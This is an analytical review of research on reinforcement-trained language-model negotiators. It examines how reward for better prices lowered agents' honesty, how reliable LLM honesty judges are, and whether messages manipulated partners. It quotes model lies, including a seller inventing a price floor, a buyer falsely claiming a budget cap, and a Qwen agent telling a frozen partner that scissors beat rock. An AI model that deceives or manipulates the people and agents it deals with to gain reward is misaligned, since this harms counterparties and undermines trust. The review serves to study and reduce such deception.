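Buyer-only training used a frozen seller and always the version where only the buyer was informed. Seller-only training reversed these roles. Joint self-play covered all four versions and both roles. The researchers turned off Qwen3-8B's long reasoning to save money, but the model still wrote one to three sentences of private strategy before each message. After training, they compared each agent with the untrained model on the same scenarios, in about 320 games per version.

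### How honest were the models to begin with?

Untrained Qwen3-8B was fairly honest. Its informed players averaged about 2 on the scale, so they typically kept their limit private without misleading anyone.

Five other models scored much lower for honesty, although the researchers had not trained them to bargain. When only one side was informed, that side's average score was between 1.0 and 1.3 for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the settings differed a little. For example, these models had six rounds instead of four. Still, a second judge, GLM 5.2, also rated the untrained Qwen3-8B agents most honest. Training seems to have brought Qwen3-8B closer to the other models' level of dishonesty.

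Misleading the other side didn't get those five models better prices. The uninformed player did better in all five cases, although economic theory predicts that an informed player will take most of the surplus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took only 29% of the surplus as an informed seller, while its uninformed copy took 70%. Uninformed buyers often opened with bids below the seller's true limit, which they couldn't see, and informed sellers conceded too easily.

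Agents can also become more deceptive without changes to their weights. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models compete for a client's contract, review how it went, and then rewrite their own instructions. After one rewrite, the share of turns with deceptive content rose for all six. For GPT-5, it rose from 64% to 78% when the prompt neither allowed nor forbade deception. This isn't message drift as defined here, and the task was a sales pitch, not a negotiation over price.

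### Training one side

The table shows how the price and the trained player's honesty changed. The price change is measured in the trained player's favour, as a fraction of the surplus, and covers only completed deals. In a game with a $1.00 surplus, a change of 0.45 means 45 cents.

| Trained side | Price, version used in training | Honesty, version used in training | Price, neither informed | Honesty, neither informed |
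|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 0.45 | −0.35 | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 0.46 | −0.36 | 0.12 | −0.20 |
| Seller, GRPO | 0.35 | −0.44 | 0.48 | −0.74 |
| Seller, CISPO | 0.47 | −0.72 | 0.49 | −0.85 |

Honesty fell more for sellers than for buyers, especially in the version where neither side was informed, which they had not trained on. A fall of 0.85 is most of the way from "withholds information" to "makes misleading claims". The small KL penalty in these runs did not prevent the change.

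The seller trained with CISPO pushed prices so high that the average deal was slightly worse for the buyer than no deal. In the version used in training, the average price was 102.5% of the way from the seller's limit to the buyer's. With limits of $1.00 and $2.00, that would be $2.025. The game's rules cap the price at the bid, so the frozen buyer must have bid above its own limit in many games. A buyer that was also learning would have had a strong incentive to stop.

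The aggressive sellers also reached a deal in fewer games, a drop of 13 percentage points for the GRPO seller and 28 points for the CISPO seller. Unlike the price changes, the paper's figures for each side's gains and losses in these runs are hard to interpret. They are supposed to cover only completed deals, where one side's gain must equal the other's loss, yet in the GRPO run the buyer loses 0.51 of the surplus and the seller gains only 0.31.

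The researchers repeated the tests on more expensive goods, in four price bands from $1–$10 up to $1,000–$10,000. In every band, training on cheap groceries still moved prices in the same direction, and the informed players' honesty fell according to both GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2.

Training made buyers more trusting and sellers less trusting. When neither side was informed, buyers' credulity rose by about 0.11, while sellers' fell by 0.40 with GRPO and 0.65 with CISPO. These results deserve less weight because the scores from GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 agreed much less on credulity than on honesty.

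### Training both copies together

Joint self-play also lowered the seller's honesty, but by less than seller-only training did. When neither side was informed, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO, compared with 0.74 and 0.85 in seller-only training. The buyer's honesty didn't change detectably with GRPO and fell by 0.12 with CISPO.

The jointly trained agent's smaller fall in honesty doesn't show that self-play preserves honesty. The seller-only agent spent all its training as a seller in one version of the game, whereas the jointly trained agent had to learn two roles in four versions, with a partner that changed as it trained. Any of these differences could explain the smaller fall, and the researchers didn't test them separately.

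In most versions, the two copies moved further towards the seller's side, although one might expect copies with the same weights to settle near an even split. When neither side was informed, the price rose by 0.15 of the surplus with GRPO and 0.23 with CISPO. The exception was the version where only the seller was informed, in which the price barely moved with GRPO and fell by 0.04 with CISPO.

Joint training also lowered total welfare, which on this scale equals the share of games that end in a deal, since the surplus is fixed. When only the buyer was informed, CISPO self-play reduced that share from 90.0% to 83.1%. The seller's average gain rose by 0.15 of the surplus, but the buyer's fell by 0.22.

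The paper's main text reports a welfare loss of up to 0.14 for self-play. According to the appendix, that figure comes from games where the jointly trained model sold to an untrained buyer. In games between two trained copies, the loss was at most about 0.08.

Reward training doesn't always lower total welfare. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model as sellers to negotiate contracts of seven to ten terms with frozen GPT buyers. They trained every size at two learning rates. At the lower rate, the two larger sellers gained mostly at the buyer's expense, and the two sides' combined score didn't change detectably. At three times that rate, the combined score rose by about 0.04 on a scale where each side can score up to 1.

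Two differences from the haggling study may explain this. A contract with many terms gives both sides room to gain, and Tabacof and Joglekar penalized the seller 0.3 points for failing to reach a deal, while a haggling seller that failed got nothing. Tabacof and Joglekar's main results don't cover honesty, so they can't show whether a seller that keeps reaching deals also stays more truthful.

### How far can the judges be trusted?

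The average honesty ratings look fairly reliable, but the ratings of individual conversations don't. The 0.98 correlation from the first section is between the two judges' average ratings, by GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2, across 16 experiments. Five of these used the untrained commercial and Qwen3.5 models, and the other eleven used versions of Qwen3-8B. Some of that agreement is easy to achieve, since the judges only have to rate untrained Qwen3-8B as more honest than, say, Claude Opus 4.7. Both judges also gave lower honesty ratings after training in every price band, which is better evidence that training had an effect.

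To test agreement on individual games, Miceli-Barone and colleagues had three judges rate the same 640 conversations. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two judges put all conversations in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.3 means two judges order 65% of conversation pairs the same way.

| Judges | Seller's honesty | Buyer's honesty |
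|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GLM 5.2 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

GPT-5.2, the main judge, was the one that disagreed with the others. It also rated sellers played by GPT-5.2 about 0.3 points more leniently than Claude Fable 5 did, though this can't have affected the results for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 agreed better on a larger set that included the trained agents, with a tau of 0.64 for sellers and 0.50 for buyers, possibly because the agents in this set varied more in honesty.

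The comparison with a human rater is weak evidence. One of the researchers rated 20 conversations without seeing the judges' scores. The rater's ranking correlated with Claude Fable 5's at a tau of 0.42, but with GPT-5.2's at only 0.07, which is indistinguishable from chance. However, the researchers had chosen 15 of the 20 conversations because the judges disagreed about them, so agreement on typical conversations is probably better. The rater was also stricter than GPT-5.2, by 0.63 points on average. If that holds more widely, GPT-5.2's scores overstate the agents' honesty.

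A bigger gap is that the paper reports no human ratings of what Qwen3-8B wrote after training. All 640 conversations, including the 20 that the human rated, came from the five untrained models.

### Is the judge rating the words or the price?

The judge sees the offers as well as the messages, so it may count a greedy price as a dishonest statement. That would treat a change in bargaining as message drift, which is a change in what the messages say.

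The paper's examples give some reason to worry. The clearest lies come from untrained models. In one game, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller could accept as little as $1.32 for a loaf of bread but told the buyer, "I can't go below $2.30". GPT-5.2 gave the seller 0 for honesty, as the scale requires. The paper's only example from a trained agent also got 0, but the seller's printed message just asks for "a fair price that benefits both parties" alongside an offer above the buyer's limit. The seller may have lied in the second round, which the paper doesn't print.

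The frozen seller's honesty rating fell by 0.10 to 0.12 when the researchers trained only the buyer with CISPO, and the frozen buyer's rating rose by 0.16 to 0.20 when they trained only the seller with CISPO. The frozen model's weights hadn't changed, so this can't be message drift in that model. Either the frozen model answered differently because its partner bargained harder, or the judge's rating of one player affected its rating of the other. Small changes in these ratings therefore mean little, including the buyer's 0.12 fall in joint self-play. The falls of 0.7 or 0.8 for trained sellers are much too large to dismiss this way.

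Evidence also suggests that the judge responds to more than price. The researchers retrained the buyers without converting rewards to ranks, a step that affects how strongly training reinforces each attempt.

| Buyer training | Price change in buyer's favour | Change in honesty |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with ranks | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| GRPO without ranks | 0.37 | −0.30 |
| CISPO with ranks | 0.46 | −0.36 |
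| CISPO without ranks | 0.40 | −0.18 |

With CISPO, dropping the ranks halved the loss of honesty but reduced the price effect by only 13%. If the judge's honesty scores simply reflected prices, the two effects should have shrunk by similar proportions. But these are single training runs, so a repeat might give different numbers.

An easy, direct test would be to hide the offers from the judge and have it rate the same messages again. Without the price, the judge would still catch "I can't go below $2.30" but would have no basis for giving a 0 to a polite request for a fair deal. The private strategy notes might also show whether trained agents planned to mislead more often. The researchers don't report either analysis for the trained agents.

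For now, the most reasonable reading is that training made Qwen3-8B's overall behaviour more misleading, though the size of the increase depends on the judge. It is still unclear how much of the change is in the wording.

### Why GPT-3.5 seemed to become more honest

Liao and colleagues ran the GPT-4 check described in the first section on 500 self-play games per round. The check flagged lies about values, impossible proposals and broken agreements alike. In the semi-competitive game, GPT-4 flagged 27% of messages before training and 6% after it. In the cooperative game, the share fell from 24% to 4%.

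The researchers contrast this with the deception that Lewis and colleagues reported in 2017, and conclude that sending mostly honest and accurate messages can be a reasonable strategy even when the players' interests conflict. That may be true, but we can't conclude from these figures that lying became rarer.

The main problem is that untrained GPT-3.5 made many mistakes, such as inventing items. Suppose that before training, 26 of every hundred messages were inconsistent by mistake and one was a useful lie. If training cut the mistakes to two and raised the lies to four, the total would fall from 27 to 6 even though the model lied four times as often. The researchers don't report the three kinds of inconsistency separately.

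The cooperative results suggest that most of the flagged messages were mistakes. A cooperative player has no reason to lie about its values, since a lie can only make the best division harder to find. Yet untrained GPT-3.5 had almost as many flagged messages in cooperative games as in semi-competitive ones, and training reduced both by about 20 percentage points. If many of the flagged messages had been strategic lies, the difference between the two games would probably have been bigger.

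The measure could also miss deception. A player can pretend to want an item, as the 2017 agents sometimes seemed to, without stating a false value. The measure also doesn't flag a player that hides its preferences, though that player would score only 2 on the haggling scale.

To validate GPT-4's labels, the researchers labelled 100 messages themselves and agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of them. This agreement rate is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 can spot the lies that remain after training, because most messages were consistent. If ten of the 100 were inconsistent, a judge that called every message consistent would agree with the researchers 90% of the time.

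The two studies also rewarded different improvements. In the first rounds of self-play, GPT-3.5 could beat the average score by reaching almost any deal, and inventing items made deals harder to reach. Untrained Qwen3-8B already reached a deal in 90% of its haggling games in at least one version, so it could improve mostly by getting a better price. Training would therefore probably remove mistakes from GPT-3.5's play and encourage Qwen3-8B to bargain harder, including by making misleading claims where they help. The studies also used different models, games and training methods, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

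### Penalising falsehoods

If rewards for good deals can make an agent less honest, the obvious fix is to reward honesty too, but *Conversational AI for Positive-sum Retailing under Falsehood Control* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2022), an early attempt by a separate group, shows how this can go wrong.

Researchers trained a buyer and a seller, both based on the small language model T5, to negotiate at a fruit stand. The seller knew the quality of the apples, bananas and oranges and the profit on each, while the buyer knew only its own preferences. The buyer and seller were separate models that both learned, so this was not self-play between copies. The researchers also mixed in regular training on human dialogues.

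A simple program looked for claims that a fruit was the best or the worst and checked them against the true qualities. A seller that made a false claim of this kind lost 2 points, more than the 1 point for selling the best item. The researchers tested ten training checkpoints on 423 scenarios.

| Seller | False "best" or "worst" claims |
|---|---|
| People | 18 |
| Imitation only | 32 |
| Reward training, no penalty | 6 to 41, depending on checkpoint |
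| Reward training with penalty | 0 or 1 |

Even without the penalty, nine of the ten checkpoints made fewer false claims than the imitator. Rewarding sales therefore didn't usually make this seller less truthful, at least by this narrow measure. The seller's reward was partly aligned with the buyer's, since the item that was best for the seller depended on both profit and the buyer's satisfaction.

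The penalty almost eliminated false claims, but it removed true ones as well. At eight of the ten checkpoints, the program apparently found no claims, true or false, about the best or worst fruit. Some versions of the seller stopped writing "the best". The penalty had itself caused a form of message drift, because the easiest way to avoid a false claim was to avoid the phrase.

Liao, Dong and colleagues then tried two gentler versions, one that halved the penalty and one that kept it in full but gave the seller half a point for using such expressions. Both gave unstable results, with false claims at some checkpoints and silence at others, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

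### Rewarding accurate beliefs

A better reward would distinguish between silence and useful information. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, proposed a measure that does this, called belief misalignment. It compares the listener's beliefs with the facts before and after the conversation:

(error after − error before) / number of messages from the speaker

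Suppose a house has no garage, and a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. The error in the buyer's belief is 0.5. If the seller hints at ample parking and the buyer's estimate rises to 90%, the error becomes 0.9, even if the seller never mentions a garage. If the seller says nothing about it, the error stays at 0.5. If the seller admits there is no garage, the error falls towards zero. Another language model estimates the listener's beliefs. The full measure adds up the errors for all the features of the house and rescales the total to run from 0 to 1.

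Belief misalignment matched people's judgments of deception better than simpler measures did. Twenty people rated how deceptive the speakers were in 60 dialogues from tasks that included Deal or No Deal. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.67 for a count of the statements that a language model judged deceptive.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B as a seller trying to persuade a buyer to attend a house showing. Only the seller learned, so these results come from training against a fixed opponent. The training methods included PPO, a policy-gradient method, and KTO, which learns from examples marked as good or bad.

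| Seller | Task score | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarded for task score | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, rewarded for low misalignment | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, rewarded for both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, rewarded for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper's headline result is that PPO reduced deception by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned model. Compared with the model PPO started from, the reduction was 74%.

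Abdulhai and colleagues say that this came without a significant loss of task performance, although the average task score fell from 0.52 to 0.40. Something about the training itself seems to have caused the drop, and the honesty reward may not have contributed, since KTO training for the task score alone also ended at 0.40. Among the three KTO sellers, adding the honesty reward cut misalignment by about a third and barely changed the task score. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues did even better, reducing misalignment to 0.25 while keeping the original task score.

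Honesty would probably be a greater disadvantage in haggling. A home seller can admit that there is no garage and still get the buyer to visit, but a rice seller who admits that it would accept $1.00 gives the buyer a good reason not to pay $1.50. A reward for accurate beliefs would therefore conflict directly with a reward for the price.

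## Did the messages persuade, or did the offers do the work?

Outcomes depended mostly on the offers rather than the messages, at least in haggling. When researchers removed the messages from games between jointly trained copies of Qwen3-8B, the average price moved by less than a tenth of the surplus. Messages mattered more for some agents that had trained against a frozen partner. The clearest case of a model persuading its partner to accept a worse deal also comes from that kind of training, in a coin-splitting game.

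A practical definition of manipulation is wording that changes the partner's price, or its willingness to accept, while the offers stay the same. Suppose a seller asks $7.00 and writes either "Here is my price" or "Another buyer is on the way". If the buyer bids $6.00 after the first message and $6.40 after the second, the wording raised the bid by 40 cents. If the buyer bids $6.00 both times, the wording had no effect on the bid. Under this definition, an honest argument also counts as manipulation if it changes the price. Honesty ratings can't show whether the messages persuaded, because a lie may have no effect.

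### The same pleasantries at a higher price

Miceli-Barone and colleagues print the first round of two games over a 5 kg bag of salt. The seller's limit is $4.52 and the buyer's is $6.17. Untrained Qwen3-8B plays both sides in one game, and copies of the model trained through joint self-play with CISPO play both sides in the other.

The two sellers' messages are nearly the same. The untrained seller writes, "Let's discuss a deal that works for both of us", and the trained one writes, "Let's discuss a mutually agreeable deal." But the untrained seller asks for $5.50, and the trained seller asks for $7.00, which is 83 cents more than the buyer can afford. The untrained pair settles at $5.84 and the trained pair at $6.50. The buyer goes from saving 33 cents to losing 33 cents, while the seller's profit rises from $1.32 to $1.98.

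The untrained pair agreed in the first round, before either side had read the other's message, so the text can't have affected their price. The trained pair agreed in the second round, after one exchange of messages.

The buyer also changed, so the $7.00 ask may not explain the whole difference. The trained buyer opened at $5.50, well below the untrained buyer's $6.17. For the price to be $6.50, it must then have bid at least that much in the second round, which was above its own limit. Training may have made the buyer give in more easily, or a bland message may make a high ask look more reasonable than the number alone would.

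### Taking the messages away

The researchers tested how much the messages mattered by having their agents play with and without them. Without messages, the agents saw only each other's offers. Each agent played 80 games with messages and 80 without in each of the four versions of the haggling game, with no further training.

The table shows the average price of completed deals in the version the buyers had trained on, where only the buyer knows the other side's limit. Zero is an even split, +0.5 is the buyer's limit and −0.5 is the seller's limit.

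| Agent | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | +0.187 | +0.215 |
| Trained buyer, GRPO | −0.147 | −0.148 |
| Trained buyer, CISPO | −0.217 | −0.012 |
| Trained seller, GRPO | +0.430 | +0.453 |
| Trained seller, CISPO | +0.509 | +0.280 (two deals) |
| Joint self-play, GRPO | +0.319 | +0.314 |
| Joint self-play, CISPO | +0.366 | +0.360 |

Without messages, the CISPO buyer's advantage over an even split nearly vanished. From this result, Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that "buyer-side training exploits the text channel".

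The GRPO buyer doesn't fit that conclusion. It trained on the same games with the same reward, and its price was practically the same with and without messages. The CISPO result is also less striking than it looks, because untrained buyers paid 0.215 above the midpoint when there were no messages. The CISPO buyer still did about 0.23 better than that without messages, compared with a lead of about 0.40 over untrained buyers with them. More than half of its gain from training therefore remained without messages. These leads are approximate because one set of untrained games is the baseline for all six trained agents.

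The statistical evidence for the CISPO result is modest too (p = 0.018). The researchers made 31 comparisons of this kind. If the comparisons were independent and messages never mattered, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 43%.

The version where both sides know both limits gives better evidence that trained buyers used their messages. Removing messages there raised the GRPO buyer's price from −0.239 to −0.067 and the CISPO buyer's from −0.222 to −0.038 (both p < 0.001). But the untrained buyer's price also rose, from +0.061 to +0.146, so the trained buyers lost only about a third of their lead over it. Bluffing about a limit can't explain even that third, because both sides could see the true limits.

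Messages helped trained buyers in some versions of the game, but most of their price advantage didn't depend on text. The broader claim that buyer training works through language isn't fully true of either buyer, and it is false for the GRPO buyer in the version of the game that buyer trained on.

The CISPO seller depended on messages in a different way. In the version shown in the table, it closed 63% of its games with messages and 2.5% (two deals out of 80) without. In the version it trained on, where only the seller knows the other side's limit, removing messages cut its deal rate from 76% to 30% but hardly changed its price (+0.525 with messages, +0.518 without). Both prices are above the buyer's limit, so some frozen buyers overpaid even when the seller couldn't write to them.

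The seller seems to have set the price through its demands and used its messages to manipulate the buyer into accepting rather than walking away. However, removing the messages doesn't hold the offers fixed. A seller that had always written a message with its price may have conceded less when it could send only the price, and the buyer had lost its own messages too. The researchers don't compare the offers made with and without messages, or give the other trained agents' deal rates without messages.

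In joint self-play, the seller's messages showed little sign of persuading the buyer. When neither side knew the other's limit, removing the messages changed the GRPO agent's price from +0.197 to +0.220 and the CISPO agent's from +0.240 to +0.237. In the two versions where the seller knew the buyer's limit, removing them raised prices by 0.06 to 0.08, which suggests that the messages had, if anything, helped the buyers.

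A stronger model might benefit more from its messages. When untrained GPT-5.2, the only other model in this test, played a buyer that didn't know the seller's limit, it paid 0.178 less than the midpoint with messages and 0.095 less without them, so messages accounted for nearly half of its advantage. When it played an uninformed seller, removing messages hardly changed its advantage. The weak effects in joint self-play may therefore partly reflect an 8-billion-parameter model's limited ability to use messages.

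A cleaner test would replay a trained agent's offers to a frozen partner, once with the trained agent's messages and once with the untrained model's. Any difference in the partner's next bid would come from the wording.

### A buyer that learned to open at $10

The boldest claim about persuasion comes from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, which trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 buyer to haggle over Amazon products with a frozen seller built on the same model. A program stopped the seller from agreeing to a price below its cost. The buyer's reward was the share of the surplus it captured, or zero if there was no deal, and it lost a full point for bidding above its budget or breaking the required format. Each of the 60 updates used 512 negotiations of up to six rounds.

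The paper divides the training into four phases:

| Updates | Paper's name for the phase | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Aggressive greed | Opening bids fell sharply from close to the buyer's budget |
| 12–20 | Temporary deadlock | Opening bids hit a low, and the deal rate was the lowest of the run |
| 20–30 | Rational concession | Opening bids rose slightly, and deals recovered |
| 30–60 | Advanced persuasion | Opening bids fell again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal |

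The buyer improved on products it hadn't trained on. Its share of the surplus in completed deals rose from 24% to 84%, and its deal rate rose from 73% to 92%.

Low opening bids caused deadlock early in training but not later. The buyer may have learned to defend those bids with words, but it could also have learned how quickly to raise them after a refusal. The paper tracks only the opening bid and the final price, so we can't tell from its curves whether the wording improved or the concessions were better timed.

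Its main example has the same problem. The product is a bottle of cologne listed at $70. The buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24. The untrained buyer opens at $50, then bids $56 and tells the seller this is its maximum. The seller accepts, so the buyer captures none of the surplus.

The trained buyer opens at $10 and writes that it is "really tight on budget". The seller replies that it can't go below $30. The buyer offers $25, the seller asks for $35, and the buyer bids $30, writing, "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller accepts, which gives the buyer 79% of the surplus.

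The last message is false, since the buyer had another $26 to spend. It may also have worked, because the seller's private notes give the buyer's claimed cap as one reason to accept. But the seller also wrote that $30 is comfortably above cost, and it had named $30 itself after the first bid. A $30 bid with no message might have ended the game the same way. The two buyers' opening bids were $40 apart, so we can learn very little about the effect of their wording by comparing them.

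The paper also cites longer negotiations in the last phase as a sign that the buyer was talking the seller down. But according to an appendix, the number of turns in games where a deal was possible peaked around update 20 and later settled at a lower level. Even if negotiations did get longer, a buyer that raises its bid in small steps would also need more turns.

Games with a stubborn seller are more suggestive of persuasion. The researchers told the seller to refuse almost every offer and praise its own position. The trained buyer still reached a deal in 40% of these games, compared with less than 1% for the untrained buyer and 6.6% for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. The trained buyer may have found words that worked on the seller, or just made offers the seller would accept. The paper doesn't report the bids in these games, and none of its experiments removes or swaps the messages.

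### Bigger gains, plainer wording

Tabacof and Joglekar examined more closely what trained agents do differently. They trained their four Gemma 4 sellers against fixed opponents, then tested them against two new buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. Scores run from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the seller's best possible contract. The last column shows how often the seller named any contract terms in its opening turn, before training and after training at the higher learning rate.

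| Parameters | Score before training | Gain, lower rate | Gain, tripled rate | Opened with terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.4% → 0.1% |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.023 | 0.089 | 4.4% → 20.7% |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.063 | 0.076 | 2.4% → 76.6% |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.078 | 0.080 | 26.0% → 99.7% |

At the lower learning rate, larger models gained more. At triple that rate, the 4.5-billion-parameter seller gained the most, so the gains depended on the learning rate as well as on model size. The two smaller models also have a different architecture from the larger ones, and the researchers trained each model only once at each rate. They don't propose a general rule about size.

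The larger sellers changed their offers a great deal. Before training, they usually opened with small talk. After training at the higher learning rate, they opened by naming six or seven of the contract's terms. If the buyer had accepted those opening terms, the 12- and 31-billion-parameter sellers would have scored about 0.74 and 0.76. Their final scores were about 0.13 lower, as would be expected if they opened with an ambitious demand and then made concessions. At both learning rates, at least three quarters of these two models' gains came from terms such as price, on which the two sides' interests are opposed.

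The ambitious openings can't explain all of the gains, because the 4.5-billion-parameter seller gained the most while opening with terms in only about a fifth of its games. Tabacof and Joglekar say they can't tell from their data whether the openings caused the gains. Testing that would require making the sellers use a fixed opening.

The wording became more uniform in some runs. At the higher rate, 30.3% of the largest seller's messages began with the same three words, compared with 14.4% at the lower rate. Its three most common openings covered 63.7% of its messages. Its negotiations were also shorter, at 7.3 turns instead of 10.7, but its score was about the same.

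The smallest seller shows that an agent can score higher while its prose gets much worse. Tabacof and Joglekar trained another copy of it at ten times the lower rate, and it scored 0.050 higher than the untrained model. Over half of its messages began with "I appreciate", up from 16% before training. In 91.6% of its messages, the text the buyer read included a fragment of the code for its formal offer. It also sent unfilled template slots, such as "specializing in [mention your specialty]". In failed negotiations, it repeated the same refusal to concede in all twelve of its turns.

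This seller gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra and nothing detectable against Claude Sonnet 5. Its training partners were all GPT models, so it probably learned something that works specifically on them. That could be a phrase, a pattern of offers or a habit of conceding little, but it didn't require polished writing.

The researchers didn't separate the effect of the wording from that of the offers, though they came close by accident. An early version of their testing software deleted the seller's prose before the buyer saw it. Fixing the software moved some sellers' scores by up to about 0.4, several times the largest gain from training. But the fix also doubled the number of turns the seller could take and changed how the model sampled its words, so it is unknown how much of the difference came from the missing prose.

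### Honest messages and greedy proposals

Piche and colleagues' coin-splitting game makes it easier to separate the effect of messages from the effect of offers. Two players split ten coins, each worth 10 points to the player whose private rock-paper-scissors hand wins and 1 point to the other. After exchanging messages, the players submit their claims at the same time, so within a round a player can influence the partner only through messages.

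If the player with the winning hand takes all ten coins, the two players average 50 points. If both claim all ten, they get five each and average 27.5 points. The roles change over ten rounds, so both players do better overall if they tell the truth and let whoever has the winning hand take the coins.

According to Piche and colleagues, the models that became greedy in ordinary self-play, with both copies learning by GRPO, still told each other their hands honestly and then each claimed all the coins. The messages were informative but had no effect on the split. That makes sense, because an agent gains nothing by lying to a partner that will claim everything anyway.

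Training against a fixed opponent produced lies that worked. Qwen2.5-7B trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, and after about 50 steps the smaller model began to earn more and the larger one less. Sometimes, when Qwen held scissors against rock, it told its partner that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that the partner should claim less. GPT-OSS-120B complied. In the printed example, its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and didn't consider that the claim might be false. A similar run against GPT-5 nano had the same outcome.

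Of the examples in these studies, this one comes closest to the definition of manipulation. The partner made its claim after reading the lie and before seeing the agent's own claim for that round. However, the partner could also have been reacting to earlier rounds, and Piche and colleagues don't say how often the lies occurred. Still, the example suggests that an agent has a reason to lie to a partner that doesn't learn, even in a game where co-trained copies kept telling the truth.

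To get cooperation without being exploited, Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, a method from earlier work on small networks. In ordinary training, the weight on what an agent writes in round t is its advantage, A₁(t), which measures how much better it scored from that round on than in other attempts at the same game. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

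A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, and the sum runs over the agent's own advantages in all earlier rounds k. The discount γ gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. In the coin game, γ was 0.96 and β was 2.

Suppose an agent gives up the coins in the second round. This costs it a little (A₁ = −0.2) and helps its partner (A₂ = 0.6). If the first round went well for the agent, with an advantage of 0.5, the added term is

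2 × 0.96 × 0.6 × (0.96 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55

The total weight is then about +0.35, so training makes the generous move more likely. If the first round went badly, with an advantage of −0.5, the added term becomes −0.55 and the total is about −0.75, so training discourages generosity. Over many games, the agent learns to be generous to partners that have treated it well and to stop when they haven't, although the formula doesn't directly reward honest messages.

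The table shows average points per round. The cooperative agent learned from the sum of both players' scores, and the greedy agent came from ordinary training.

| Agent | With its copy | Against the greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents trained with Advantage Alignment got most of the benefits of cooperation and lost little to a greedy partner. When the researchers froze one of them and trained a new agent against it with ordinary GRPO, the new agent learned to cooperate, whereas the agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B had learned to exploit it.

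The agents' messages must have stayed informative, although Piche and colleagues didn't measure honesty separately. In six of eight runs, the agents claimed nearly all the coins when they had the winning hand and almost none when they had the losing one. An agent can't tell which it has from its own hand, because if it holds rock, its partner is equally likely to hold scissors or paper. The agents could have matched their claims to their hands so closely only by learning about each other's hands from the messages.

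The other two runs became greedy. Piche and colleagues say the failed runs went wrong because the probabilities used for training no longer matched those of the text the model had generated. The bad updates led to what they call language drift, often replies that broke the required format. When they tried the method on Olmo 3 7B, another model, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the output became malformed. They print no samples, so it is unclear whether those agents still wrote readable English.

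## What keeps the messages in readable English?

Teams that train language-model negotiators often combine several safeguards, such as a KL penalty, a partner that doesn't learn and a separate field for the offer. They rarely test each safeguard on its own, so the evidence for each is mostly indirect.

### A charge for leaving the reference model

Facebook's 2017 team kept its agents close to human English with a frozen partner and regular supervised updates on human dialogues. A KL penalty needs no human dialogues, because a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning serves as the standard. Training then tries to maximise

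E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is the text the agent writes, r(y) is its reward, π(y) is the probability that the agent writes it, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model would. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the texts the agent writes, and β sets the price of each unit. The best possible policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective in terms of π*. It becomes β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on the agent, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

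At this optimum, two messages that earn the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, however small β is. A penalty would therefore favour English in the hat-and-book game, where English and the swapped code earn the same reward. But if a strange message earns 0.01 more than a normal one, its odds relative to the normal one rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, at β = 0.001, and by only 28% at β = 0.04.

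Two of the bargaining studies penalize the same departure from the reference model very differently because they use different values of β, the weight on the KL penalty. Suppose an agent's KL divergence from the reference model is 10 nats, so that the agent is about 22,000 times as likely as the reference to produce one of the agent's typical messages. Miceli-Barone and colleagues set β to 0.001, so the penalty for their haggling agents would be 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, or one cent of a $1.00 surplus. Tabacof and Joglekar set β to 0.04 for their contract sellers, so the penalty would be 0.4, more than four times the largest average gain any of their sellers made (0.089).

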